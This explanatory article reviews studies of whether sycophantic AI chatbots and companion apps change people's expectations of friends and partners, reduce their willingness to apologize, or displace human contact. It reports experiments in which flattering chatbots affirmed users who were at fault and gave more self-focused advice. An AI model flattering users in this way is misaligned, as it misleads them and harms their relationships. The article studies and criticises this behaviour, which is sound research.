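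Self-reports are also difficult to interpret because people often don't know why they have changed, and users of AI companions may have reasons to give a one-sided account. Several of Chen and Hiniker's participants were ashamed of the relationship or hid it from friends. Someone in that position may have a well-rehearsed explanation of how it helped them, or may blame it for too much.

The hardest problem is reverse causation, since people who are already disappointed in others have more reason to seek out an AI companion. The man who wants more comfort and obedience from a partner said that his mother had always been emotionally abusive. The woman who finds it hard to comfort others turned to her companion when her boyfriend wanted to break up with her. The woman who could accept a loveless marriage had fought with her father after learning that he was cheating, and had decided that family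 relationships were exhausting and AI was easier. Her father's cheating may have lowered her hopes of marriage more than any chatbot did. A survey today would show all three attached to a chatbot and let down by people, but it might show the same even if chatbots hadn't changed their expectations.

None of the 13 people Lee and colleagues interviewed had set out to fall in love with an AI, and some had started by using it for job applications or creative writing. But about half said the companion met emotional needs that the people around them did not, so they may have been disappointed in those people before the unplanned romance began.

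Loneliness could also lead people to chatbots, which could then make them lonelier. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a study that followed people over several months. The researchers found initial evidence for both steps but urged caution, and in one of their analyses heavier chatbot use was not followed by weaker social connection. Feeling lonelier is also different from expecting more of other people. To find out whether companions raise expectations, researchers would have to ask people what they expect of others before they start using one, and ideally assign the companions at random.

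## What do controlled experiments show?

In a controlled experiment, researchers randomly assign people to chatbots, so those who were already disappointed in others should be spread evenly across the groups. The most direct test is a set of five such experiments, run between January and April 2026 with 3,075 people in the United States. After three weeks, people who had discussed their problems with a sycophantic AI were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who had talked to a less flattering one.

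The experiments were preregistered, which means that the researchers recorded their main predictions and analyses before they collected the data.

### Three versions of one chatbot

The researchers used the same model, GPT-4o, throughout and changed only how it responded. They instructed the sycophantic version to affirm the user. For the neutral version, the model answered without instructions about whose side to take, and a second step removed any validation from the answer, because chatbots tend to side with the user even when nobody tells them to. A challenging version started from a hidden exchange in which a user seemed to ask the model to point out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning.

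The neutral version of the chatbot, which neither flatters nor criticizes, helps separate the effects of flattery from those of criticism. Without it, a difference between people who talked to a flattering chatbot and people who talked to a critical one could be due to either.

All three versions were equally available and free of needs, so the experiments isolate the effect of agreement. A companion that argued with its users but was available at any hour might still change what they expect of people, but these experiments could not detect that effect.

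### After one conversation

The first two experiments tested what kind of support a sycophantic AI gives. In one, 228 people rated how much different kinds of support from either someone close or a chatbot mattered to them. In the other, 391 people discussed a personal situation with the sycophantic or neutral version of the AI. The sycophantic version provided the emotional support and boost to self-esteem that people usually associate with close friends and family.

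In Study 3, 592 people described a situation they wanted advice on and named the person they would normally ask. They then discussed the situation with either the sycophantic or the neutral version of the AI. Compared with the neutral group, those who talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to be understood by the person they had named (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the matter enough (d = 0.26).

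Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 a small effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.18 means a random person from the sycophantic group has about a 55% chance of expecting more effort than a random person from the neutral group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

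Expecting more effort is a prediction about a friend, not a higher demand on her. The prediction may be correct, but the participants never had the conversation that would have tested it. The feeling of having talked enough is perhaps more worrying, because people who feel that way may not call the friend at all.

The researchers also examined whether people's impressions of the AI, such as feeling understood by it, could explain these effects. This analysis is weaker than the main comparison because they could randomly assign the chatbot version but not the feeling of being understood, and people who feel understood easily may differ in other ways.

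### After three weeks

In Study 4, the researchers assigned 1,364 people to one of the three chatbot versions or to a group without AI sessions. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, each at least seven turns long, on topics they picked from a list. The topics involved doing something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose them because uncritical approval could do real damage.

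People who used a sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at an average of 5.51 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.70 for those who used a less flattering AI, so both groups were fairly satisfied. The gap between how well people felt understood by other people and by the AI shrank from 0.56 to 0.13, and users became almost as likely to seek personal advice from the sycophantic AI as from close friends and family.

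The sycophantic AI did not reduce the time people spent with others or how well they felt understood by them, and its users were in no worse a mood than people using the other versions. If people felt as well understood by their friends as before, the gap must have narrowed mainly because they came to feel better understood by the AI.

A higher comparison level would produce roughly this combination, with friends as understanding as before and users a little less satisfied with them. But the researchers did not measure users' standards directly, and the AI's advice could also explain the drop in satisfaction. The sycophantic AI gave more self-focused and less prosocial advice than the other versions. Someone who refuses to help a friend, with the chatbot's approval, may well get along worse with that friend over the month without expecting more of them.

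The satisfaction result also calls for caution because satisfaction was one of many exploratory measures the researchers collected alongside their four main outcomes, and the more outcomes a study has, the more likely one is to differ by chance. Comparing two chatbots also doesn't show whether either group was less satisfied than it would have been with no chatbot. The group without AI sessions answered only the first and last surveys, so it provides no week-by-week baseline.

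The researchers found no sign that people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice responded more strongly on the main outcomes. This is some evidence that the effects are not limited to a vulnerable few, although a study that finds small effects overall will often miss differences between subgroups.

The researchers argue that even small effects could matter across hundreds of millions of users. That would require the effects to last, but three weeks is too short to show whether they would grow, level off or fade once the novelty wore off. The participants were also discussing set topics with a general-purpose model from 2024. A person in love with a character on a companion app might be affected more, or differently.

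### A similar claim about pornography

An older claim about unfavorable comparisons shows why a result like this needs to be replicated. In 1989, the psychologist Douglas Kenrick and colleagues showed people in relationships either abstract paintings or nude centerfolds. Men who saw the centerfolds rated their partners as less attractive and reported less love for them, while women's ratings did not change. Kenrick told Slate (2016) that seeing so many beautiful women changes a man's assumptions about "the universe of possibilities". His explanation closely resembles the argument about AI companions.

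The finding became a textbook example, and campaigners used it to argue that pornography harms couples. Rhonda Balzarini and colleagues at the University of Western Ontario repeated the experiment three times, with larger samples and advice from Kenrick, and found no effect in men or women. Balzarini told the psychology news site PsyPost (Dolan, 2017) that the original study's small sample may have exaggerated an effect that is tiny or doesn't exist.

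The question isn't completely settled. *Heterosexual men rate partners less favorably after pornography exposure* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which 144 people watched half an hour of one of three pirate films, one of them pornographic. Heterosexual men who saw the pornographic film rated their partners as less attractive and desirable than those who saw the other films did. However, about two-thirds of the participants were women, so fewer than 50 men were divided among the three films.

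The three-week chatbot experiment was far larger than either of these, so a fluke is less likely. But its satisfaction result is still a single exploratory finding and, like Kenrick's, it fits an appealing theory.

Kenrick was shocked by the failed replication and offered a different explanation for it. He suggested that pornography had become so common that a few more pictures made no difference, saying, "Maybe the damage has been done." Chatbot experiments could have the same problem. If years of using ChatGPT have already changed what people expect, giving them three more weeks of it won't reveal much.

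### Making up after an argument

Sycophantic AI can also affect relationships by making people less willing to apologize. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), the *Science* study that Perry's commentary accompanied, first compared 11 AI models with human advice-givers. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than the humans did. In a set of disputes where a Reddit community had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models took the user's side 51% of the time.

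They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these disputes and read a reply that either approved of what they had done or did not. Approval made them less willing to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing or changing their behavior. The reduction was 28% in one experiment and 21% in the other. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat. Those who talked to the sycophantic model were 10% less willing to repair the relationship and felt 25% more strongly that they were in the right.

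Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, 75% of those who received a non-sycophantic reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who received a sycophantic one. Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which the preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), suggests as a reason for the difference.

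The drop was smallest in the most realistic experiment. All three experiments measured people's intentions just after one exchange, so we don't know how many later apologized. In the imagined disputes, the non-sycophantic reply also said the person was wrong, which matched the community's judgment. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more willing to apologize, rather than from flattery making them less willing.

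These results support the worry about lost feedback better than the worry about rising standards. A husband who is sure he was right doesn't apologize to his wife, but he may expect no more of her than he did before. She may have good reason to be disappointed in him.

### Trials with companions and supportive chatbots

The experiments above tested agreement during conversations about personal problems. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, tested a companion app as a whole. They assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days, and 155 finished.

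The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in "social health", an 18-item scale that includes how people feel about their spouse, relatives and friendships. If three weeks with Replika had made people markedly more disappointed in their partners, scores on this scale should have shown it, but a small effect would probably have been missed. With fewer than 80 people in each group, a difference needs to be about d = 0.45 to have an 80% chance of being detected, and the effects in Study 3 were around half that size. Averaging 18 items could also hide changes in how people felt about a spouse.

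The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company, support and someone to talk to after one week and after two (1.95 against 1.46 on a 5-point scale after the first week), though not at the end. If Replika had been relieving the loneliness that leads people to see their friends, we would expect this desire to be weaker. However, the questions didn't specify human company, so some of these people may have wanted to talk to Replika.

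Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike thought it had affected their relationships more, and mostly for the better. Their social health scores didn't match these reports, which is a reason to be careful with favorable self-reports from companion users. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group had used the app again, while 62% of the other group had kept playing the word games. So most of the Replika group were not very interested in their companion, and someone who chooses a companion and uses it for a year may respond very differently.

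A person can also compete with a supportive chatbot better than the argument assumes. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports a trial of 296 first-semester students at the University of British Columbia. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" called Sam, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, by around 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam reduced loneliness no more than the journal did, although it did ease bad moods.

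Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did. But students were more likely to respond in kind to a person, and more likely to keep texting that person afterwards than to keep chatting with Sam. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that a chatbot's users miss the chance to give something back, as Smith and colleagues also argue. The trial didn't vary the partner's needs separately, though, and a fellow student differs from Sam in many other ways. For example, two students might meet in person. No student tried both kinds of partner, so the trial doesn't show whether two weeks with Sam would have made a classmate seem dull.

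### Time with other people

Researchers have also tested whether chatbots take up time that people would otherwise spend with each other. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day over four weeks. By the end they socialized less and were less lonely than at the start, but both changes were tiny (regression coefficients of −0.02, on scales of 0 to 5 and 1 to 4). Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so holidays or the time of year could have caused either change.

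Participants who used ChatGPT for longer each day socialized less (−0.05) and were lonelier (0.03). But they chose how long to chat, so, as in a survey, this doesn't show that longer use caused either difference. For example, some may have used ChatGPT more because their friends were away.

A recent experiment instead tested the effects of giving up AI, and its results also help address Kenrick's worry that the damage has already been done. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks saw more people in person, spent more time socializing and became less lonely than those who stopped for one day (β = −0.10). They were still less lonely two weeks after they resumed using AI (β = −0.16).

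Few of these people were using ChatGPT as a companion, and 84.4% said they used it most often for productivity. Without it, some asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to ChatGPT. This is good evidence that chatbots can displace human contact, but these users seem to have turned to ChatGPT because it was convenient, not because other people had disappointed them.

### Could users or developers fix it?

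Letting people choose their chatbot may not lead them to a less agreeable one. In Study 5, the last experiment, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, labeled only A, B and C, and picked the one they would most like to go on talking to. They picked the sycophantic version 54.6% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

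The researchers conclude that a menu of personalities is unlikely to be enough, and that prevention will depend mainly on changing the models. That conclusion is reasonable for the majority, but after only three turns with each version, 45.4% picked one that didn't flatter them, and a menu might serve them quite well. The researchers also propose testing warnings about long-term effects and prompts that ask users to reflect.

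Making a chatbot sound colder, or reminding users that it is a machine, would probably not make them more willing to apologize. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies had much the same effect whether the tone was warm or neutral and machine-like, and whether participants believed an AI or a person had written them.

Developers can reduce the flattery, as the neutral version of GPT-4o shows, but they may not want to. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the sycophantic models more and were more inclined to use them again, so a company that made its chatbot less agreeable could lose customers to one that didn't. Cheng and colleagues therefore call for outside accountability.

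Changing the models in this way would address only agreement. The researchers who ran the five experiments expect that chatbots with long memories and access to a user's emails could make people feel understood with very little effort, whether or not the chatbots flatter them. A user of such a chatbot might still find it tiring to explain everything to a friend from the beginning.
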